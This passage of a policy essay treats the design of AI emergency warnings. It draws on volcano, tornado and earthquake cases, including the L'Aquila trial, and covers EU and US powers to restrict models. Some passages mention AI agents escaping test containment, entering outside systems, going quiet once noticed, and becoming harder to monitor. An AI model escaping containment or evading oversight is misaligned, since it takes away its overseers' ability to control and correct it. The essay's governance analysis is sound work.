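The ski resort of Mammoth Lakes, California, lies beside a large volcanic depression. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area in May 1980, and scientists found that the ground had risen by about 25 centimetres. In May 1982 the USGS issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of the three levels it then used, but no eruption followed. The Los Angeles Times reported the notice just before a holiday weekend, when local officials had not yet heard about it.

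Many residents blamed the USGS for a slump in business and house prices, and some warned its geologists to get out of town. The notice was only partly responsible, because the United States was in a recession and the earthquakes had already frightened people. The economists Richard Bernknopf, David Brookshire and Mark Thayer later found that the hazard notices affected investment and what owners thought their homes were worth, but not the number of visitors. Relations improved after the USGS took local officials to meet their counterparts near Mount St Helens.

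Nobody had ordered an evacuation, so the announcement itself caused the harm. Officials who apply the cost–loss rule should count a warning as a measure with its own cost, even if they aren't asking people to do anything. The town did benefit from the warning, because the county then built a second road out.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

The best evidence that false alarms reduce compliance comes from tornadoes in the United States. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. In 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes had prompted evacuation orders but come ashore further north. They found,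 however, that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

One possible explanation is that tornado warnings are frequent and brief, while people can follow a hurricane for days and understand why it missed them. AI alarms would be rare, like hurricanes, but most people couldn't see the danger approach or recede. False alarms therefore might or might not make people less likely to heed later AI warnings. Public trust may also matter less for AI, since many protective measures would be orders to a few companies, which have to comply whether or not they believe the warning. The greater risk is that a false alarm makes ministers reluctant to sign the next order.

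Officials can include this effect in the cost of acting. In the hospital example, suppose a false alarm would make the next justified withdrawal 10% less effective, a loss of $160 million, and there is a one-in-ten chance of needing another withdrawal before people forget the false alarm. That adds $16 million to a measure that already costs $120 million. This is worth counting, but far too small to justify the Colombian government's refusal to risk any false alarm.

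### A sample alert scale for AI

Published plans for AI emergencies already contain parts of such a scale. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidance from a Chinese standards committee that sets four severity levels for incidents and divides the response into four phases, from prevention to recovery. A separate framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Zhang and colleagues want China to require *frontier safety policies*, in which a developer commits in advance to the safeguards it will apply if its models cross set thresholds of dangerous ability.

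These policies follow Marzocchi and Woo's advice to write the rules in quiet times. But a developer that writes its own thresholds and runs its own tests has a strong interest in finding that it hasn't crossed them. Zhang and colleagues also focus on preventing emergencies, and compare their approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. The invented scale below also lists who may order each action.

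| Level | Evidence | Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0. Normal** | Routine tests show nothing unexpected | Regular testing and reporting | Nobody needs to |
| **1. Unusual** | A credible report, or a test result near a yellow line | The developer keeps all logs, adds monitoring and gives the vetting body access | The vetting body's chair |
| **2. Elevated** | Independent testers confirm a dangerous ability, or an agent has entered an outside system without serious harm | Access for vetted users only; no wider release; warnings to likely targets | The AI regulator, for 14 days |
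| **3. High** | Safeguards against the confirmed ability have failed, or intrusions continue after the developer tried to stop them | Withdrawal from public use and from all internal use except isolated tests | A minister, for seven days at a time |
| **4. Emergency** | Serious harm is under way, or the model is running on machines its developer doesn't control | Shutdown wherever possible; disconnection of affected networks; the national emergency plan | The duty official at once; a minister must confirm within 24 hours |

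The evidence column gives no dates because the time windows at Pinatubo caused so much confusion. The vetting body would set the level, and the officials in the last column would decide whether to use the powers that came with it. At Pinatubo, only the director of PHIVOLCS could set the level, which avoided conflicting announcements from scientists on different sides of the volcano. An AI body should also give the task to one person or a small group. Whoever sets the level should be able to go straight from Level 0 to Level 4, since a danger may not pass through the stages in order.

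The experts can give orders only at Level 1, where they can require logs to be preserved, because this imposes little burden and delay could destroy evidence. At Level 4 there may be no time to find a minister, so a duty official acts first. Most governments would need new legislation to give the experts and the duty official these powers. In June 2026 the US government had to use export controls, which legislators wrote for other purposes, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

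The scale also needs rules for lowering the danger level. Volcanoes sometimes go quiet just before they erupt, so the Pinatubo team had to wait a week before going from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours before going from 3 to 2. An AI agent might also go quiet because it has finished a stage of its task, or because someone has noticed it. A wait of several days would be reasonable after an intrusion. For a confirmed ability, the level should fall only when new safeguards pass an independent test, because waiting doesn't show that the danger has passed.

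### How much evidence should come before costly action

Many people who accept a scale like this would still disagree about how strong the evidence must be at each step. California Governor Gavin Newsom said regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies.

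Some past cases support their position. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and it stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysis. A mistaken AI rule could similarly harm people by withdrawing a model they rely on, and a government may find a permanent law hard to repeal.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A record of safe operation can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years, and that Bommasani's article didn't list five co-authors'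 ties to technology companies.

The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it, and not everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling. Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is about who can produce the evidence. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to adopt process rules now, because these rules can bring out the missing information.

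The two sides are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence before highly committal policies, and a duty to keep logs or report incidents is not highly committal. The cost–loss rule supports both positions, since it justifies cheap measures at a low probability of harm and expensive ones only at a higher probability. It can't settle the rest of the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about how large the losses could be and whether anyone can estimate the probabilities.

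In an emergency, officials could require more evidence the longer a restriction lasts. A regulator might need only a credible report and one supporting test to restrict a model for 14 days. To renew the order, it would have to show that the evidence had become stronger or that the company had refused to hand over records needed to settle the question. Without the exception for refusals, a company could end a restriction by withholding its logs until the order expired.

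## What the public is told

In the spring of 2009, a swarm of small earthquakes was under way around L'Aquila, a city in the mountains east of Rome. Italian officials could not stop the earthquakes and evacuation was not an option, so their main response was to tell residents not to worry. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Courts then spent years establishing what the experts and officials had said, so the case is unusually well documented.

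### The swarm, the technician and the one-hour meeting

The earthquake swarm began in October 2008 and grew stronger over the winter. Schools often closed as a precaution, and cracks appeared in many buildings. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), who drew on more than 1,100 pages of court documents for *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, count over 100 tremors near L'Aquila in March 2009. Their interviewees said that the city had no civil protection plans, although experts had known for at least 20 years that many of its buildings were in poor condition.

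Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory near the city, added to the anxiety. He believed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) found that at least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. They saw no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake, though some later accounts said he had been right.

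Officials were making unfounded predictions too. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection agency announced that it foresaw no more shocks, and that afternoon a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible, to complain that nobody should ever promise such a thing. In the same call he said he would send the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people". He also told her they would conclude that frequent small shocks release energy, so the big one would never come.

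That theory is wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases roughly 2,800 times as much as a magnitude 4. The 100 small shocks that Bertolaso described would have released less than 4% of the energy of the earthquake that followed.

The scientists were members or guests of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government on disasters. They met from 18:30 to 19:30 on 31 March. The minutes name 19 people. Six were the scientists later put on trial, and most of the others were local and national officials.

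### What the experts said and what people heard

Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had claimed the support of the scientific community in a television interview earlier that day, before the commission met. According to Imperiale and Vanclay, local and national media broadcast this interview instead of the speakers' statements at the press conference after the meeting.

| | Scientists at the meeting, according to the minutes | De Bernardinis, in the interview |
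|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a large earthquake** | Stronger tremors were unlikely, but a big earthquake would come sooner or later | There was no danger |
| **Meaning of the swarm** | It predicted nothing | It was favourable, because the ground was steadily releasing energy |
| **What to do** | The authorities should strengthen buildings and plan better | Have a glass of Montepulciano wine |

The scientists' version was much more careful, but it was little help to someone deciding where to sleep that night, because they discussed the chance of a large earthquake at length and said little about which buildings might collapse in one. The scientists also had reason to suspect how officials would use their words. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, said during it that he had heard De Bernardinis's comments to the media. Stati closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that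 would let her reassure the public. Barberi then appeared at the press conference with Stati, De Bernardinis and the mayor. Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter* reports that officials there told people the minor shocks did not raise the risk of a major one.

That was also false, because a swarm does make a large earthquake more likely. Jordan and colleagues note that such probabilities can rise by orders of magnitude and still stay below 1% a day. An accurate announcement would have told residents that a destructive earthquake was more likely than usual but still unlikely on any given night, and that many of the city's buildings might not survive one.

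The earthquake came at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Two smaller shocks had struck in the hours before. Prosecutors later argued that some residents who would normally have gone outside after such shocks stayed in bed because officials had reassured them.

### What the trial was about

Prosecutors accused the seven defendants of assessing the earthquake risk negligently and of giving the public misleading information. They did not claim that anyone could have predicted the earthquake, though people often describe the case as a trial of scientists for failing to do so. Mackinnon (2014), for example, opened a report on the appeal by writing that seven scientists had faced jail "for failing to predict" it. The seventh defendant, De Bernardinis, was involved as a government official.

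In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. He called their risk assessment "too approximate, generic and ineffective". According to Nature, he also banned them from public service for life and ordered compensation totalling €7.8 million. In November 2014, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which Mackinnon reports was suspended. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, published by Italy's national geophysics institute (INGV), records that the highest court made the six acquittals final on 20 November 2015. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. Bertolaso was tried separately and acquitted in 2016.

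The courts disagreed mainly about whether the scientists had a duty to inform the public. Billi thought they shared the department's duty to do so fairly and should have corrected anything misleading. The appeal judges thought the scientists were only advising the department, which alone was responsible for what it announced. The appeal judges also pointed out that no regulation described a proper risk assessment, so the scientists could not have broken such a rule.

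Imperiale and Vanclay accept that the law left the judges little choice, but they are much harder on the scientists and call the meeting "only a political stunt". Their strongest evidence is that Barberi and another scientist, Mauro Dolce, each phoned Bertolaso that evening to report that the meeting had gone as instructed. The call to Stati leaves little doubt that Bertolaso wanted a performance, but it is less clear that the scientists changed their views to provide one, since most seismologists would have agreed that a large earthquake was unlikely that week.

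A vetting body could avoid most of this with a rule about timing. No official should describe a finding before the experts have reached it, and the body should publish the finding in its own words when officials announce their decision. Reporters in L'Aquila could then have compared the interview with the scientists' actual view the same evening, but the formal minutes are dated 6 April, the day of the earthquake.

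### Publishing probabilities before anyone is worried

Two weeks after the earthquake, the Italian government authorised an international commission on forecasting. Bertolaso appointed its members, which was awkward given his part in the affair, but they came from nine countries and their chair, Thomas Jordan, worked in California. In their 2011 report, they recommended giving the public short-term probabilities from open sources that are "authoritative, scientific, consistent, and timely". They also recommended that experts update the forecasts regularly and keep testing them against what happens, and that officials standardise their alert procedures and apply what social scientists have learned about communicating risk.

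The commission reasoned that "information vacuums can spawn informal predictions and misinformation", and Giuliani had filled such a vacuum. But Jordan and colleagues admitted that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add to long-term ones, and none of the six countries they surveyed had a full national system.

Regular publication also stops a meeting from being news. Bertolaso told Stati to make clear that fear wasn't the reason for the experts' visit. He would have had less need to do so if the experts had issued a bulletin every month. An AI body could publish a short statement each month, even when nothing has changed. In quiet months, its staff would also have time to test message templates on ordinary readers, which is hard to do in the two hours before a press conference.

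Japan's Pacific coast faces the Nankai Trough, where earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more strike every century or two. An expert panel reviews the area monthly, and the Japan Meteorological Agency publishes the results. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near the trough's western end. The agency convened the panel and issued its first "megaquake advisory" about two and a half hours after the earthquake.

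The agency took its probability from a count of past earthquakes. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide between 1904 and 2014, six preceded one of about magnitude 8 or more in the same area within a week. That is 0.4%, which officials described as roughly one in several hundred. The official estimate at the time was a 70% to 80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake within 30 years, or about 0.09% in an average week. The risk had risen about fivefold but was still very small.

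Officials asked people in 707 municipalities to carry on as normal for a week while checking their emergency supplies, furniture and escape routes. But shops ran short of bottled water, some resorts closed their beaches at the height of the summer holidays, and hotels lost bookings. Railways slowed some bullet trains. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, which probably undermined the advice to carry on as normal. The advisory ended on 15 August without a great earthquake, the expected outcome for about 199 out of 200 such advisories.

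The government reviewed the episode and revised its guidelines in August 2025 to help local authorities and businesses decide which activities to continue. The following month, because scientists disagreed about the method, its earthquake committee replaced the single long-term estimate with two 30-year probabilities, one of 60% to 90% or more and the other of 20% to 50%. Depending on which figure is used, a 0.4% chance in a week could be three to thirty times the normal risk. An agency that had announced only "the risk is five times higher than usual" would have had to withdraw the claim a year later, but the 0.4% figure would have needed no correction. It is safer to give the probability first and the comparison second.

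In January 2025, another earthquake struck the same area, just below the size that triggers an advisory. The panel met that evening and decided not to issue one. In December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, the agency issued the first advisory under a similar system for Japan's northern coast. It put the chance of a larger earthquake at about 1%, and none followed that week.

### Two statements about the same AI alarm

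The earlier example of a model that might black out part of a country shows what a good announcement would need. All the details here are invented. A nervous press office might write:

> We are aware of reports about a recently released AI model. Experts are monitoring the situation closely, and there is no cause for alarm. The public should remain vigilant. We will provide more information in due course.

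The same office could instead write:

> Government testers confirmed on Monday that an AI model called Example-4 can break into a copy of a power company's control network. We have no evidence that anyone has used it against a real one. Our panel thinks this model is unlikely to cause a serious blackout, by which we mean at least 100,000 people without electricity for six hours. Seven members put the chance in the next 90 days at 1%, and two put it at 10%. The two groups disagree about whether real power companies are better protected than the test network. The developer has limited the model to vetted users. We sent power companies a security update today, and they should install it by Friday. You don't need to change your plans, but if you or someone you live with relies on electrical medical equipment, check that your backup works. We are inspecting two power companies' systems and will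 publish the results, or explain why we don't have them, at 17:00 on Thursday 12 March.

Press offices like vague statements because nobody can prove them wrong. But when officials tell the public to be both calm and vigilant without naming anything to watch for, people who are already worried will assume that the officials are hiding something.

The longer version is riskier. Some newspapers will lead with "10%", and if the blackout happens, critics will quote the words "unlikely" and "you don't need to change your plans". The panel can defend both phrases because it stated the odds and its reasons at the time, a defence De Bernardinis didn't have after saying there was no danger.

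The time of the next update may be the most useful line. It gives reporters a reason to wait and the panel a deadline. The panel has to give the update on time even if it has learned nothing, since a missed update would start the rumours again. It should also not promise good news, because a sentence like "we expect to lift the restrictions on Thursday" would pressure the inspectors to find the networks safe.

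Putting the word "unlikely" next to the number also matters, because many people misread the word "possible" in the Pinatubo alerts. "1%" alone can mislead in either direction, because some readers treat any official number as a warning and others round it down to zero.

### Findings that could help an attacker

Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described new attacks on two encryption methods, because neither affected any system in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses that did affect systems in use, and they handled these very differently.

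The public learned of the problem from the US government on 2 December. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged the owners of national security systems to move immediately to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA, ONCD (the White House cyber office) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) announced that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

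These statements are compatible. A weakness may be too hard to exploit widely today and still be serious, because replacing encryption takes years and spies are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. But readers had to work this out from two press releases. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Anthropic had also published a separate, theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods on 30 November, and many people confused the two.

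In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) described how others tried to fill in the missing information. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption used on the web were affected. A former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the warnings. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the secret was an attack on a widely used type called 256-bit elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right, withholding the name protected very little; otherwise, some companies may be fixing the wrong systems first.

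Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while cybersecurity shares soared. One US official felt the need to say that "people don't need to hoard food".

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement to reduce alarm. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. The table lists their choices and the arguments on each side.

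| Information | What the companies did | Why publish it? | Why withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaknesses exist** | Published | Owners of affected systems start replacing them | Rivals learn that a search will succeed |
| **Which methods are safe** | Published: the US government's post-quantum standards | Owners know what to move to | It narrows down what is affected |
| **Which methods are affected** | Withheld | Owners can fix the most exposed systems first, and rumours stop | Attackers know where to look |
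| **How hard an attack would be** | Only that there is no immediate threat to the public | People can judge the urgency | It may hint at the method |
| **How the attack works** | Withheld | Other experts can check it | Attackers can copy it |
| **The companies' own deadline** | Published: the first half of 2027 | Others can see how seriously the finders take it | Hardly any reason |

Withholding the attack method is easy to defend, since a software update can't fix a flaw in the mathematics. Withholding the names of the affected encryption methods is more debatable, but the advice to adopt post-quantum methods is much the same whichever older ones are affected. The companies could have said roughly how difficult an attack would be, such as whether it would take the resources of a government or a criminal gang. That would have given owners far more information than "not an immediate threat"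 while revealing little about how the attack works. The companies also did not say when they would release more details.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had addressed the dilemma a day earlier, and the companies cited her argument. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to assess and respond to a discovery. But she distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

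Soghoian's updated account cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research. The agency had also proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. The day before the report, the companies had not mentioned a shutdown. An agency that breaks codes may gain from keeping a weakness secret, so it is a poor choice to decide alone what the public hears. Soghoian wants the civilian standards agency, NIST, to speak for the government, and wants outside cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk.

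A vetting body that withholds the method behind a claim could still give a few outside experts full access and let them publish their own view of how serious the problem is, who should act and by when, provided they keep the method secret. The body should also set a date for reconsidering each item it withholds, and bring that date forward if the item leaks. Otherwise a temporary precaution can easily become permanent, because officials rarely get into trouble for keeping information secret.

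### Protecting advisers from prosecution

Experts who fear prosecution may refuse to serve, or may hedge their statements until they are useless. PreventionWeb reported a warning from the American Geophysical Union that the L'Aquila case could deter scientists from advising governments. In October 2012, the commission's president at the time, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned in protest at the verdict. One resignation is weak evidence of a lasting effect, but experts had reason to fear prosecution. The six scientists waited more than five years between indictment and final acquittal, so a law that only ensured their eventual acquittal would have given them little protection.

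The British government already promises to cover the civil liability of advisory committee members who acted honestly, in good faith and without recklessness. This protection would cover compensation claims but would not stop a criminal case like the one in L'Aquila. A statute for an AI body should therefore state that an honest assessment is not an offence merely because it turns out to be wrong. It should also protect advisers from lawsuits by companies, a risk seismologists rarely face, because a developer whose shares fall after a warning has a motive to sue and the money to do it.

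The protection shouldn't cover an adviser who knowingly misstates the evidence, hides a conflict of interest or agrees on the conclusion before the meeting. Whether it should cover gross carelessness is a harder question. Excluding carelessness would keep advisers answerable to victims, but almost any plaintiff can allege it. An independent inquiry could decide whether there is a case before a prosecutor or claimant may bring one.

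A good record also offers protection. Nobody recorded the L'Aquila meeting, so the courts had to reconstruct it from minutes and witnesses. An AI body should record its meetings and have members approve the written finding before they leave. If an official misquotes the finding, members should be free to publish a correction at once, without permission from the official's department.

Officials need some protection too. If they can go to prison for false reassurance but face no penalty for a needless alarm, they will tend to issue needless alarms. A fair rule would protect any official who accurately reports the body's published finding, including the probability and the disagreements. Officials who improvise would still be liable for what they say.

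## What existing AI bodies can do when an alarm is raised

The European Union comes closest to having a vetting body for AI. Its scientific panel of 60 experts can send a formal warning about a model, and the Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. The United States has taken models off the market much faster, but how it judged the danger is unclear. A UK government institute tests models itself but can't order developers to do anything.

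### What happens to a warning in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the legal conditions for a model with *systemic risk*. This category is meant for the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model belongs in it if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

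"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which suits a body that must warn before it is sure. But a forecast of rapid change may not describe a concrete, identifiable risk. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not point to a particular harm. A warning on the systemic-risk ground would add little, because Anthropic's leading models are probably in that category already.

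In its alert, the panel has to name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give its reasons. It doesn't have to state a probability or a time period, though an official would find both useful.

Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, so the AI Office can't keep a subject off the agenda. However, the European Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they would do this work unpaid. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for the alert. The AI Office can respond by demanding information, evaluating the model or asking the developer to take measures, which can include withdrawing the model from the market. Before doing any of these, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it decides to do none of them, it closes the alert.

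The AI Office can postpone the two-week deadline by asking the panel for more information, because the deadline runs from the day the alert is complete and the alert counts as incomplete until the panel responds with what was asked for. The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert. The rules on publication cover the panel's opinions and recommendations but don't mention alerts, so the public might never learn of one that the AI Office closed. A simple remedy would be to publish a short explanation of each closure within a month, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

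Two weeks is also a short time for a small staff to assess a difficult claim. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people at the office work on AI safety. They can get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to its Mythos model.

### How the panel gets information from a company

The panel can't demand documents from a company directly. The lead author of a task, called the *rapporteur*, first needs the backing of at least a third of the members, or 20 people. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking the company's trade secrets into account. It can refuse, but in this case it must give reasons. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request.

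Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may see the answer, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can still withhold it if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

It is reasonable not to share a company's secrets with 60 people, but if only three members have seen the documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert must come from people who haven't. Those voters would be in much the same position as someone reading METR's redacted report. The three could help by writing a confidential summary for the others, giving their own probabilities and saying what evidence would change them.

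The Commission also appoints the rapporteur, in consultation with the panel's chair, and it is unclear how members working on their own initiative would get one. Members with a worry that the AI Office doesn't share might therefore be able to write an alert but not to request the evidence for it.

The table applies these rules to the earlier invented claim that a new model might black out part of a country within 90 days. In this example, a member raises the claim on Monday 1 March and the AI Office takes all the time it is allowed.

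| Step | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| **20 members back a request for information** | Four days (assumed) | 5 March |
| **The AI Office approves it** | Two weeks | 19 March |
| **The company answers** | Two weeks (assumed) | 2 April |
| **The panel writes an alert and 31 members vote for it** | One week (assumed) | 9 April |
| **The AI Office decides what to do** | Two weeks | 23 April |

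This takes more than seven weeks, over half the period in which the blackout might happen. The AI Office could act sooner, and the panel could skip the first three steps if it already had enough evidence. It might have enough after a victim has announced a break-in, but that is much less likely when the claim concerns test results only the company has seen.

The panel needs an emergency procedure. It could let the chair and two members request specific logs, with the AI Office deciding within 24 hours and the company answering within 48. The full panel could review the request afterwards, which would discourage careless use.

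### What the panel has done so far

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so the panel couldn't have sent any alerts in the first ten of those twelve months.

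On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy. According to the Commission, the panel discussed incidents in which people lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The meeting came 80 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

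According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts worried that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. Officials should take these concerns seriously, but as reported they are too general to support an assessment that could justify restricting a particular model.

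The AI Office was already investigating. It had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel about the first requests, which covered, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

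The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions the panel contributed after the October meeting. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A full list of breaches would be especially useful because it could begin to establish a base rate. Voluntary disclosures can't do that, since nobody knows how many incidents they leave out.

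The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, almost six months after its members were appointed. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on subjects including cyber risk, manipulation, biological weapons and loss of control, and the AI Office invited them to suggest future topics. It is normal for a new committee to still be deciding what to work on, but the panel would have been poorly placed to handle an emergency at that point.

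The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, and it mentioned none in its account of the November meeting. The panel could have sent one privately but had little need to, because the AI Office was already asking questions about the summer's incidents. The power to send an alert matters most when the panel is worried and the AI Office isn't, and there is no public sign that this has happened yet.

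### Whether EU law covers a model that is still being tested

The summer's break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that other legal experts are asking how far the EU's powers extend.

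A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, saying that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Even if the Commission is right, its argument covers only models that have already escaped. Suppose an engineer warns the panel that a model still in testing is likely to escape next week. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the panel probably could not send an alert about this one. If it did, the developer could challenge any order that followed. EU legislators could close this gap by letting the panel and the AI Office demand evidence about unreleased models above a certain size, without regulating ordinary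 research.

The AI Office is in a stronger position with models that are on the market. A regulation that took effect on 10 August, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers how developers must give the Commission access to a model for evaluation and how the Commission can impose fines. The Commission can also appoint panel members to do these evaluations, so some members may eventually test a model directly instead of reading what its developer wrote about it.

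### How the United States took two models off the market

According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on software vulnerabilities. Both arrangements are voluntary. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without using an existing law or getting a new one from Congress.

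Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing law to impose export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain from the United States. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the wider arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5.

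It is unclear who judged the danger. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, but it may not have examined these two or recommended the order. It is also unclear what had changed by 1 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the decision to "security fears". Critics in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of Claude.

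Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these explanations. A sudden order followed by a reversal 19 days later is about as likely if officials found a real danger and the company fixed it as if a political quarrel flared up and then cooled. The administration could have helped settle the matter by publishing a one-page finding that named the dangerous ability, the people who tested for it and the condition for lifting the order, while keeping the details of any attack secret.

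The next case was OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", but accepted it as the best route to wider release. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

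The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished writing its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent sharing, European and British testers could lose access to American models when they need to check a claim.

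The US Federal Trade Commission can demand company records. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that on 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally enforceable demands for documents on safety incidents. But the commission's job is to protect consumers, and an investigation of this kind usually takes months.

The June case shows that a government can restrict a model within days if it is willing to use its existing powers. It also shows the drawbacks of doing so without a vetting body. If the danger was real, the administration missed a chance to convince people of that, and companies may be more inclined to fight the next order. If it wasn't, Anthropic's customers lost access to the models unnecessarily.

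### What the UK's AI Security Institute can and can't do

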